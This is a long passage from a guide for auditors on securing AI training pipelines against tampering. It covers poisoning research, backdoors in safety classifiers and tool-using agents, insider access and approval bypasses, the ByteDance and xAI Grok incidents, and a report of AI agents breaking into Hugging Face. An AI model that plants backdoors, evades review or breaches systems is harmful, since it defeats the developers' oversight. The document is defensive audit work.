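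An attacker could poison models of every size tested with 250 documents, but not with 100. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight model.

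The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These models are small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that a commercial model goes through. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

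Poisoning a safety classifier took far fewer examples. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to flag requests related to biological harm. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor that made it pass harmful requests containing a secret phrase. The same number was enough for training sets of roughly 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, and was only about 0.1% of the largest set. They also tried an internal Anthropic classifier, once for each number of poisoned examples. The backdoor worked on 67 of 100 harmful requests with 32 poisoned examples, and on all 100 with 128.

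Some versions of the classifier resisted ordinary attacks almost as well as before, and Bowers and colleagues think an insider could probably poison it without testers noticing. They measured resistance with fixed sets of attacks, so human testers who adapt as they go might do better. They advise restricting access to the dataset.

An auditor could not apply either 250 or 32 as a safe limit elsewhere. In *SilentCall* (2026), which covers AI agents that secretly misuse their tools, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Chance also affected the results, as four runs with the same data finished with nearly identical training error but had backdoor success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

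Checking files one at a time can miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples that fail to teach a backdoor on their own can teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. An auditor might reasonably judge each file harmless and miss the effect of combining them, which is a good reason to examine the data mixture too.

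Small mistakes can spread widely too. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more and more after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to the reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher grades to answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit spread beyond it. Many goblin examples also ended up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. If a reward slightly favoured one company's products, that bias could presumably spread in the same way.

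An auditor should therefore rank a change by what the altered file feeds into, however few lines or examples it involves.

### Poisoning from outside and from inside

An outsider can poison pre-training data by publishing text where the developer's software will collect it. Banerjee and Aarne cite the security researcher Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the model DeepSeek R1 later trained on. The text let users get around the model's safety training. But an outsider usually can't tell whether a document will survive the filters or have the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray".

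Poisoning fine-tuning data generally requires inside access, because most of that data is private. An insider may also be able to read the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully than web text because they expect attacks to come from the internet. But users can influence later training through the ratings they give, and Souly and colleagues note that an outside attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply examples.

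Approvals and permissions protect much better against the insider than against a stranger who poisons a web page. If the poisoned page gets into Model A's training data, the collection software has worked as intended, nobody has bypassed an approval, and management's claim may still be true. The developer has to rely on its filters and source records instead.

An attacker might also combine the two routes. In a hypothetical scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, foreign agents steal engineers' passwords, study the filters and then publish documents that will pass them. The agents never edit a file inside the company, so the map should list who can read the filters as well as who can change them.

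### Risks and controls for Model A

The auditor can now set a control against each risk. For the example developer, the first six rows might look like this:

| Stage | What could go wrong | Control | Evidence | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and filtering | An engineer loosens a filter and harmful documents get through | A second person approves every filter change | Approval records; the filter version each job used | Mistakes; a lone insider, if the approver understands the change |
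| Pre-training code, settings and mixture | An engineer makes the model read one small source many times | The system refuses to start a job with unapproved code or settings | Job records compared with approved versions | Many mistakes; a lone insider |
| Checkpoints | Someone swaps in weights from another run | Each job signs its checkpoints, and the next job verifies them | Signature logs; hashes the auditor recomputes | Mistakes; a lone insider who cannot use the signing key |
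| Fine-tuning data | An insider adds a few dozen poisoned examples | Few people can edit the data, and a second person approves additions | Permission lists; the history of each dataset | Mistakes; a lone insider only in part, because the approver may miss the examples |
| Graders and environments | Reward code reads the model's private reasoning | A named owner checks every environment before use | The owner's list compared with the environments used | Mistakes; a lone insider who is not the owner |
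| Release | An executive orders staff to ship an untested checkpoint | Two departments must approve, and the system reports any override to the board | Release approvals; override notices the board received | Mistakes; a lone insider; collusion within one department; an executive, but only after the fact |

The last column covers only design effectiveness. The controls in most rows offer no protection if the author of a change and its approver collude.

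### How maps fail

The most common flaw in these maps is that they leave out part of the pipeline. Companies tend to document the machines that train released models better than their research clusters, where staff try out ideas under looser rules. Suppose a researcher at the example developer writes 4,000 examples for a side experiment, and they work well enough that a colleague copies them into Model A's fine-tuning data and gets the copy approved. The map shows the file and the approval but not the research cluster, where all 300 people could have edited the examples before they were copied.

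Scripts meant to be temporary cause similar trouble. An engineer writes one to repair some broken documents and keeps it in a personal folder. Nine months later it still runs before every training job, and the engineer can change it without asking anyone.

Sometimes every part of the pipeline is known, but nobody is responsible for the whole. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts the 8% error as at least the second independent accident in which Anthropic trained against the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. It speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Redwood thinks that reading what the reward code received in 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the problem.

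Contractors' systems are also easy to overlook. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concerns a safeguard against misuse rather than tampering, but a company that overlooks its contractors when it sets up one safeguard could overlook them when it sets up another.

The auditor can find omissions in the company's diagram by checking the storage logs, which should show every location that Model A's jobs read from. If one of these is a personal folder, or a research cluster that isn't on the diagram, the auditor has found a missing branch. The logs are less helpful when someone has pasted data in by hand, because they show only a new file and the name of the person who saved it.

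Staff change the pipeline every day, so even a complete map soon goes out of date. The auditor should redraw it from the job records after the release, because a diagram from February may leave out a grader that a team added in June. If a file traces back to a research cluster that kept no records, the auditor can't reconstruct what happened there and should treat the gap as a control deficiency, even if the file looks harmless.

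## Checking who has access and whether duties are separated

After identifying which files can change a model, the auditor finds out who can change those files. Often, more people can than the company thinks. Accountants call this check an access review, a standard test of general IT controls.

### The access review

The auditor starts with a full list of accounts, taken directly from the code repository, storage system, cloud provider and scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines). A list written by a manager may leave out accounts the manager has forgotten. Ideally the auditor watches an administrator export the list, because it's easy to filter out a few rows.

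The list has to include machine accounts, which programs use to log in. A script that copies data to the training machines every night has one, and each AI agent should have one too. The auditor asks who is responsible for each machine account. An account that nobody is responsible for is a deficiency even if it looks idle, because nobody would notice a stranger using it.

The next step is to work out what each account can really do. An engineer's group may belong to a second group that can write to the data store. The engineer may also know a machine account's password, or be able to edit a script that a more powerful account runs every night. The auditor can treat a person as having effective access to a file if that person could change it through any chain of steps without anyone else's help. Software can trace many of these chains from the permission settings, but it will miss a password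 pasted into a team chat. The auditor should therefore also interview staff and try a few suspicious chains on a harmless test file.

The auditor then compares this access with what each job requires. Many companies ask managers to confirm their team's permissions every quarter, but a busy manager may approve them all without checking. Timestamps can show this, for example if someone confirmed 400 permissions in two minutes. Usage records are better evidence, because an engineer who hasn't used a permission for six months probably doesn't need it.

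The auditor compares the dates people left with the dates their accounts closed, and looks for logins in between. Access keys, which programs use in place of passwords, sometimes keep working after their creator's account has closed. Staff who change teams are easier to miss, because they often gain new permissions without losing the old ones. Contractors may not appear in the personnel system, so the auditor has to check their accounts against the contracts.

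Emergency access needs a separate check. If a training run fails at 3 a.m. and the usual approver is asleep, someone still has to be able to repair it, so companies often keep a powerful "break-glass" account. Using it should alert someone outside the team, the access should expire within hours, and the next day a person who wasn't involved should review what happened. The company also has to decide whether one person may use the account alone. Requiring two is safer but slower. If the example developer allows one, an engineer could change Model A without a second person's approval, and management's claim would have to make an exception for emergencies. Frequent use is a warning sign, because a team that has forty emergencies a month is probably using the account to avoid ordinary approvals.

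### Duties that one person should not combine

With effective access worked out, the auditor can look for people who hold two duties that the company should keep apart.

| Duty | Conflicting duty | What one person could do with both |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | Approving it | Put a harmful change into a run with no second reader |
| Editing a dataset | Signing it off | Add poisoned examples and certify the dataset |
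| Writing a grader | Clearing it for use | Reward hidden behaviour without anyone else reading the grader |
| Writing checkpoints to storage | Controlling the key that signs them | Swap the weights and give the new file a valid signature |
| Granting permissions | Changing the pipeline | Take on any other duty in this table for a few minutes |
| Administering the logs | Being recorded in them | Make a change and delete the evidence |

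The last two rows matter most, because someone who can grant permissions or erase logs can get around the other separations.

At the example developer, 260 of the 300 people can write training code and the other 40 can approve it. An auditor who only compared the two access lists would find no conflict, because no one is on both.

However, six of the 260 are administrators who can edit the membership of any group. One of them could add a spare account to the approvers, use it to approve their own change, and remove it within five minutes. The quarterly review would show nothing unusual. A machine account that adds approved code to the main repository can also add unapproved code. Its password is in a settings file that 22 of the code writers can read, including three of the administrators. So 25 people (6 + 22 − 3) can add code to the main repository without another person's approval, though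 the company believes nobody can. Four of the administrators also run the log storage and could delete the record afterwards.

The controls therefore cannot support management's claim about Model A. If the auditor and the developer have defined materiality by reach, this is a material weakness.

The company can fix the password problem fairly easily by replacing the password with a temporary credential that only the merging program can obtain. To limit the six administrators, it could require a second administrator to approve every change to a group, and send the logs to storage that the security department runs and administrators can't edit. But somebody has to run the system that enforces these rules. The company can give that job to very few people and split their most powerful credential between two of them, but it can't do without administrators. If management insists that nobody has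 this kind of power, the auditor should keep looking for the people who do.

### The ByteDance case

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. The company confirmed this in October, after rumours spread online. According to Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, ByteDance said it was "seriously exaggerated" to claim that 8,000 graphics processors were affected and that losses reached tens of millions of dollars. It also said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models.

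According to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*, ByteDance then told its staff that the intern had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training jobs. The company said the intern was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources. It sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Reuters reporters Mo and Goh called a suit of that size against an intern unusual. ByteDance also sought 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode reported.

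The trial court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, reported that Tian also had to forfeit all wages, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years' wages plus some legal costs, so the award and the forfeited wages may be the same money.

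Accounts of what happened differ widely. In a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted freezing or stopping another intern's program about five times in roughly ten days. Tian said this was because the intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their jobs. Tian denied touching anyone else's experiments.

Several former colleagues then published a much more serious account. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), compares it with Tian's. The colleagues allege that the interference lasted from March 2024 until the end of July and affected two projects. One was a large video-generation project whose staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns monitoring the jobs around the clock. They also allege that Tian sat in on the meetings about the failures and so knew where everyone was looking for the cause. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had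 responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网 published its report.

According to the colleagues, the team found altered training software on one machine on 30 July. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian reportedly said it was only to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter. The next day someone found suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder.

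Which access control would have mattered depends partly on whose account is true. Tian said that one intern could stop another's jobs, and that the other intern had administrator rights and could do so more openly. If the scheduler had let only a job's owner and a small support team stop it, neither intern could have done this without administrator rights. The colleagues allege that Tian also used administrator rights to replace software installed on shared machines. To prevent that, the company would have had to deny those rights to ordinary project staff and start each job from an approved copy of the software.

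Individual logins seem to have helped, at least according to the colleagues. If the whole team had shared one account, the records would not have identified an individual. It would also have helped if someone from outside the project had led the investigation and kept its findings from people with access to the affected machines.

This kind of sabotage was also easy to notice because it made training fail, yet it went on for ten days, two months or more than four months, depending on the source. An intern planting a backdoor would have wanted every job to run smoothly, so the team would have had no reason to check the login records.

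### What developers say they do

Developers publish more about protecting weights from theft than about protecting training from tampering. The protections overlap, but a thief has to read a very large file and move it off the developer's systems, while a saboteur may only need to edit a small file on them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* protects unreleased weights with encryption, monitoring, multi-factor login, detailed logs and multi-party approval. These measures mainly address theft, but the approval rule would also help against tampering if it covers overwriting a checkpoint as well as reading one. OpenAI's wider security programme aims to protect training data from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise, which is broad enough to include tampering. SOC 2 Type 2 examinations support that programme, but they can cover customer services alone, so an auditor would have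 to check whether OpenAI's included the training systems.

OpenAI has also described "egress controls", which limit what can leave its network, and programmes to manage insider risk, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Egress controls help prevent theft but do almost nothing to stop an engineer from editing a dataset. The company made changes more relevant to tampering in August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed vulnerable shared services from its research systems, reduced standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time) and was expanding its security logs. Reducing standing privileges leaves fewer accounts for either thieves or saboteurs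 to exploit.

Anthropic (2026) still has a list of security measures from October 2024 on its website. It described them as non-binding plans, many of them already in place. To make theft harder, staff would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason, using a hardware login device and getting a colleague's approval. To guard against tampering, software packages would need provenance records, and the security team would review changes to infrastructure. Role-based permissions would cover training techniques and settings. An auditor could test all of these measures, but would first have to ask which ones Anthropic put into practice.

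Anthropic has changed its position on insiders. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects its more dangerous models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as now requiring protection against insider threats, and as recommending that the whole industry guard against everyone, including the chief executive. That is more ambitious than most corporate controls, since a chief executive can usually order somebody to grant access. The policy also refers to a security level from the research institute RAND, but RAND's scale rates how well a company protects its weights from theft, so a developer could reach a high level and still have weak controls over who edits a reward signal.

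### The cost to research speed

Researchers have good reason to dislike these controls. If each of the example developer's 300 people needs temporary access twice a day and waits ten minutes each time, the staff lose a combined 100 hours a day, the working time of about twelve people, not counting the approvers' time. Impatient staff will also look for shortcuts, such as sharing a login, that leave the company worse off than before the controls.

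Security standards can delay research for much longer than ten minutes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a significant number of OpenAI's research workloads were still on hold until they could meet a tougher standard. OpenAI was more worried about its models' hacking abilities than about dishonest staff, so this is only a rough guide to how much access controls would delay research.

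Developers usually compromise by tightening controls as a training run gets closer to release. The example developer might let all 300 people experiment freely on the research cluster, allow only 30 to change anything in a run that could become a product, and require two people for any access to the final checkpoint. Anthropic's 2024 list makes a similar distinction by applying its rules on mandatory code review and new infrastructure to production systems.

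If access is tightened only as release approaches, the early stages of training have the weakest protection, and a backdoor planted then can survive to release. It makes more sense to tighten access as soon as a run's output could end up in a product, even if the release is a year away. When an experiment on the research cluster works, the team should rebuild it from approved code and data instead of copying the files. Rebuilding a small dataset takes little work, but repeating a three-month training run may be impractical.

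Some controls, such as individual logins and limits on administrator rights, should apply everywhere because they take researchers very little time. They would also have helped in the ByteDance case, where the interference affected research work that a tiered system would probably have put under the loosest rules.

A team can also avoid the stricter rules by calling its run an experiment for as long as possible. The auditor can catch this by tracing the released model back to its first checkpoint and looking up who had access on the day that run began.

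## Checking how changes to code and configuration are reviewed

After establishing who can change the pipeline, the auditor checks how changes are reviewed before a training run uses them. At most software companies, a colleague reads each change before it is added to the main copy of the code. Some companies use software that makes this review impossible to skip, while others rely on custom. The two can look the same in a quiet month, but when a launch is close, people tend to skip reviews that only custom requires.

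### One change from request to run

Suppose an engineer at the example developer wants Model A to write shorter answers. The engineer first files a request explaining why. This step is usually a habit, not an enforced requirement, and many engineers skip it for small changes. But without a request, the reviewer has no stated purpose to compare the change with.

The engineer then edits a private copy of the code, and the repository records each saved version with its author and time. Automated tests run next, and the repository can block any change that fails them. These tests mostly check that the program runs, and reveal little about what a model will learn from it.

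A second engineer now reads the changed lines and approves them. Software can enforce this too, but in a badly configured repository, the author can add more lines after getting approval. Administrators can often skip the rule altogether.

After approval, a build system turns the code into a package that the training machines can run, and the engineer asks the scheduler to start the job. If the scheduler accepts any package, the engineer can bypass approval by launching a run from their private copy of the code. A company can easily miss this gap because its repository settings look correct.

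The auditor tests an automated rule by trying to break it. With management's permission and a harmless change, an engineer tries to merge code without approval, add a line after approval, and start a run from an unreviewed copy. If the software blocks every attempt, these few tests are better evidence that the rule works than hundreds of approval records. The auditor also needs the history of the rule's settings, in case an administrator temporarily switched it off. If staff follow the rule only by custom and no software enforces it, the auditor can't test it this way and has to examine many individual changes, and could still miss a harmful one.

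### Why settings need the same review as code

A training program reads many of its numbers and file names from separate settings files. Changing one of these can alter the model while the program stays exactly the same. Suppose the grading program computes

reward = task score − c × concealment

where concealment is 1 if the model hid a mistake and 0 if it didn't, and c is a coefficient in a settings file. A model that hides its mistake gets a task score of 1, and one that admits it gets 0.6. With c = 0.5, hiding the mistake earns 0.5, so honesty pays better. With c = 0.05, hiding it earns 0.95, and training will push the model towards concealment. The two settings differ by a single zero.

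A changed number in the data mixture can have as large an effect, and a changed file path can swap one dataset for another. The path can also stay the same while someone replaces the file, so the reviewer should approve the file's hash as well as its name. (Changes to what a dataset contains need controls of their own.)

Changes to settings can go unreviewed more easily than changes to code because researchers make them constantly, sometimes by typing new values into the command that starts a job. The job might combine a company-wide file, a team's file and these typed values, with each overriding the one before. A reviewer who sees only the team's file can't tell what the job will do. It is safer for the system to combine all the settings before review, show the reviewer the full result and how it differs from the last approved run, and block any job that uses settings the reviewer hasn't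 approved.

### Signed records and the SLSA levels

The auditor also needs evidence that the package the machines ran was built from the code the reviewer approved. A provenance record can provide it. The build system records the code version, the build options and the hash of the resulting package, then signs the record with a secret key so that any later change to the package or the record can be detected.

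Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that grades these protections. SLSA (2025) released the current version, 1.2, in November 2025. This version added a Source Track, which covers how people write and review code, to the existing Build Track, which covers how machines turn code into packages. The requirements below come from SLSA's *Source* and *Build*.

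| Level | Main requirement | Protection against an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Keep code in a version control system | Very little |
| Source 2 | Keep an unbroken history, with a record of who made each change | Helps investigators afterwards |
| Source 3 | Have software enforce the company's own rules without gaps | Depends on the rules |
| Source 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change | Blocks a lone insider, if the reviewer notices the problem |
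| Build 1 | Produce a provenance record | Almost none, because the record is easy to forge |
| Build 2 | Have a hosted build service sign the record | Deters staff who fear dismissal, though an attack may still be easy |
| Build 3 | Isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key out of their reach | Blocks most attackers |

A developer needs high levels on both tracks. With Build 3 alone, a package built from malicious code would still get an accurate, signed record. Someone could replace the package after a sound review if the developer had only Source 4.

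The SLSA community disagreed about two-party review, partly because a project with one maintainer can't do it. SLSA made it a requirement of the top source level after concluding that it was the strongest control available against many ways of tampering with source code. The example developer has 300 people, so it can't claim to have too few reviewers.

Some of Source 4's detailed requirements would help an auditor of training controls. Approval has to cover the final version of the code, including any edits made during review. Using approved code in a new context requires another approval, which would catch an experiment copied into Model A's run. If a company turns a control off, it can claim continuous enforcement only from the date it turns the control back on, so a three-week lapse in March would show up in the record.

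SLSA's review rules don't fit AI agents well. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a change that an agent submits under its own name needs two human reviewers. But if an engineer submits the agent's work as their own, the engineer counts as one of the two people, even without having read it. SLSA also lets companies permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. Its examples are programs with narrow jobs, such as copying code between repositories, and it requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent does what its user asks, so exempting the agent would also exempt everyone who uses it.

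A developer could treat a training run as a kind of build and sign a record of its code, settings, random numbers, dataset hashes and starting checkpoint. This record is harder to check than one for ordinary software, because an auditor can often rebuild a program and compare the results but can hardly repeat three months of training. SLSA's scope also excludes poor code and companies that set out to make malicious software.

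### How Google blocks unreviewed code

Several of SLSA's main ideas come from Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), a system that Google uses internally. (A binary is a program in the form that machines run.) Borg starts and manages programs across Google's data centres, and BAB is a check it makes before starting one. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the process.

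An engineer other than the author approves the code, and an isolated build system produces the program and signs a provenance record. When someone tries to run the program on Borg, Google's cluster manager, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks it against that service's policy. By default, the policy requires reviewed code and reviewed settings, including any values supplied at launch. If the program doesn't comply, Borg does not start it, even if the person has permission to run programs. Relaxing the policy also requires a reviewed change.

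In an emergency, a developer can bypass the check by giving a written reason. BAB then logs the job, keeps a reference to a snapshot of its code and alerts Google's central security team. BAB also rechecks running jobs at least once a day. Google uses BAB to automate many of the checks it once made by hand to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, so part of the system already supports a financial audit.

The check also limits which services a job can reach, because Borg gives a job the credentials to contact other services only after it passes. The example developer could likewise give the credential for writing Model A's checkpoints only to jobs built from reviewed code. Researchers could still experiment freely on the research cluster without being able to change Model A's checkpoints.

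However, Google designed BAB mainly to protect users' data, and services without access to sensitive data may have looser policies or none. A developer that copied the system would have to treat model weights and everything that shapes them as sensitive. Google also makes an exception for the iterative development of machine-learning code, which it says does not suit human review before deployment. It relies instead on "alternative controls", which are the ones that matter most to an auditor of training controls, but it doesn't describe them.

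### The xAI prompt changes

Public examples of failed review at AI developers are rare, but two concern the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users noticed a new line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the line, and Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, although users had caught the change rather than an internal review.

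At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that answers posts on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's name. xAI said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not say who made the change, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out.

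"Circumvented" could mean several things. Someone might have edited the live prompt directly, or an administrator might have switched off the review rule. Either would be a defect in the control's design, because one person could bypass it. If a colleague approved the change without reading it, the design may have been adequate, but the control failed in operation. An auditor would need to know which happened, because the remedies differ.

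xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI traced them to a code update on 7 July that had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot on X, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. That is slow for a company that had promised constant monitoring. xAI described this as an unintended effect, so the new review rule may have held. A reviewer could easily have approved the update without realising which instructions it would revive.

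xAI has a mixed record on its promise to publish prompts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that a line xAI blamed for the July posts did not appear in the published history, and called the company's manual publishing process inadequate. By November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with publishing its prompts regularly, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. But in September 2026 the prompt collection on xAI's public code page had not changed since 18 November 2025, although the company was still updating other projects there. It seems more likely that xAI stopped publishing its prompts than that they stayed the same for ten months. An auditor would care most about xAI's promise on review, which outsiders cannot check.

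These were easy cases because a prompt is plain text that takes effect at once, and xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old version. A change to training leaves no suspicious sentence for users to find. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company was using other methods, possibly fine-tuning, but nobody outside xAI could tell. If an unauthorised change had reached the weights, xAI might have had to return to an older checkpoint and repeat the training.

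### What reviewers catch

An approval rule stops sabotage only if the reviewer notices something wrong, and experiments suggest that reviewers often don't. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines that contained one planted security flaw. The flaw was a common type that takes no great expertise to spot. The researchers then told participants that the code had a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Even then, 60 of the 146 (41%) failed to find it.

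Instructions can help reviewers a great deal. In a later experiment with 150 participants and two planted flaws, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) told some reviewers to concentrate on security and gave others no such instruction. The first group was about eight times as likely to detect the flaws. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws. The example developer could easily ask anyone who approves a grader to look for sabotage. However, the experiment measured only one review per person, and the effect may well fade by a reviewer's thousandth review.

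The participants had never seen the code before, and people who work on a project every day might do better, but they still miss defects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 real security defects that had got past reviewers who knew the project, Chromium OS, an operating system for which review is mandatory. That count doesn't show what share of defects reviewers catch.

 

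All of these flaws were, or resembled, honest mistakes. *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* tested deliberate flaws. It used nine machine-learning projects and altered versions of them that led to a different research finding. Each auditor received a project with a 50% chance of sabotage, estimated how likely sabotage was, and suggested up to five fixes.

The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that an auditor rates a random sabotaged project as more suspicious than a random honest one. Gemini's first suggestion was right for 42% of the sabotaged projects, and at least one of its five suggestions was right for 53%. People with two hours and AI help scored 0.68. Their first suggestion was right for 38% of the sabotaged projects, and at least one of their five was right for 54%.

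Gemini found nearly all the errors in code or mathematics within five suggestions. Auditors did much worse on bad settings and data choices, and in four cases every auditor's success rate was below 20%. Reviewers seem weakest at catching bad settings, which is another reason to take settings seriously.

Nine projects is a small sample, and newer models would probably do better. A reviewer at the example developer also sees only the lines that changed, which should be easier than searching a whole project. But sabotage there would be far rarer than one case in two. If an AI reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of 40,000 changes, staff would have 400 false alarms a year, fewer than two per working day. At a 50% rate they would have 20,000, and would soon stop reading them. In the experiment, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors all tended to raise too many false alarms, partly because honest research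 code contains many odd choices.

### Evidence that a reviewer understood the change

An approval record proves that someone using a particular account approved a particular version at a particular time, but not that the person read the change or understood what it would do to the model. Management's claim about Model A is only that changes were approved, so it could be true even if no approver had read them.

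The workload alone gives reason to doubt that every change is reviewed carefully. The example developer has 40 approvers for 40,000 changes a year, or about four each per working day. If a careful review takes 45 minutes, each approver would spend three hours a day on reviews. Some will do this, and others will skip the careful review because they trust a colleague they have worked with for years.

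The auditor can look for signs of haste, such as a 600-line change approved in 40 seconds, or an approver who has not rejected or questioned anything all year. Written questions and requests for corrections suggest more careful review, though a short, obvious change may not need any. The auditor can also ask an approver to explain what a past change did and how it could have gone wrong. If the approver can't explain a change to the reward signal, for example, someone else probably should have reviewed it.

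A more direct test is to plant harmless flaws and count how many the reviewers catch. A few senior managers would have to know, and the system would have to stop the test changes from reaching a real run. If reviewers caught 30 of 50, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and to reviewers who aren't taking part in sabotage.

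The company can use the results to decide where a second reader is worth the delay. A corrected spelling mistake in a comment needs little attention, but a new coefficient in a grader might need a specialist who can predict its effect on training. If nobody available can predict it, the team can first try the change on a small model and give the reviewer the results.

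## Checking the controls over training data

A reviewer can read a changed line of code and often work out what the program will now do. Training data is harder to review, partly because there is so much of it. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If all 300 people at the example developer each read 300 tokens a minute around the clock, they would need more than 2,000 years to read all of it.

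Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so a company could pay people to read one. But those readers couldn't predict an example's effect the way a programmer can predict what a line of code will do, because the effect depends on the rest of the dataset. A few hundred bad documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, and each might look like a slightly odd web page.

Companies therefore mostly control how data gets into a dataset and who can change it afterwards. The auditor tests those controls and may read some of the data as a supplement.

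### Recording where data came from

A source record gives the origin of each document or example. The European standards body ETSI, in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers to document how they obtained public training data. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection. ETSI reasons that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If someone reports in June that a website carried poisoned pages in February, a developer with these records can check whether it collected any of them.

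The record for model-written examples should include the model's instructions as well as its name and version, because someone could have told the model to favour a person or company. Staff also edit data after collecting it. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners advise storing each lasting edit as a new entry with a note of what changed, to preserve the original.

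The auditor picks examples from the finished dataset and asks for the record and saved original of each. This check often fails at merged files, where several sources have been combined under a vague label such as "web, cleaned".

A false source label is harder to catch. An insider who adds examples by hand could label them as a contractor's work. The auditor can check for this by comparing the dataset with the contractor's delivery notes, much as an accountant compares invoices with goods received. If the contractor delivered 12,000 examples but 12,040 are labelled as its work, the developer needs to explain the extra 40.

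### Fixing a version

Approving a dataset is only meaningful if the dataset doesn't change afterwards. The company computes a hash of every file, then a hash of the list of those hashes. This second hash identifies that version of the dataset. Training jobs should load the dataset by this hash, not by a name like "latest".

The NSA recommends that a dataset be signed when it arrives and that whoever revises it later sign the revision. If the database fails its signature check at the start of a training run, the company should abort the run and audit the database. The auditor asks for the list of versions and recomputes some of the hashes from the stored files. If no check has ever failed, the auditor can ask staff to start a test job with a deliberately altered copy and see whether the job aborts.

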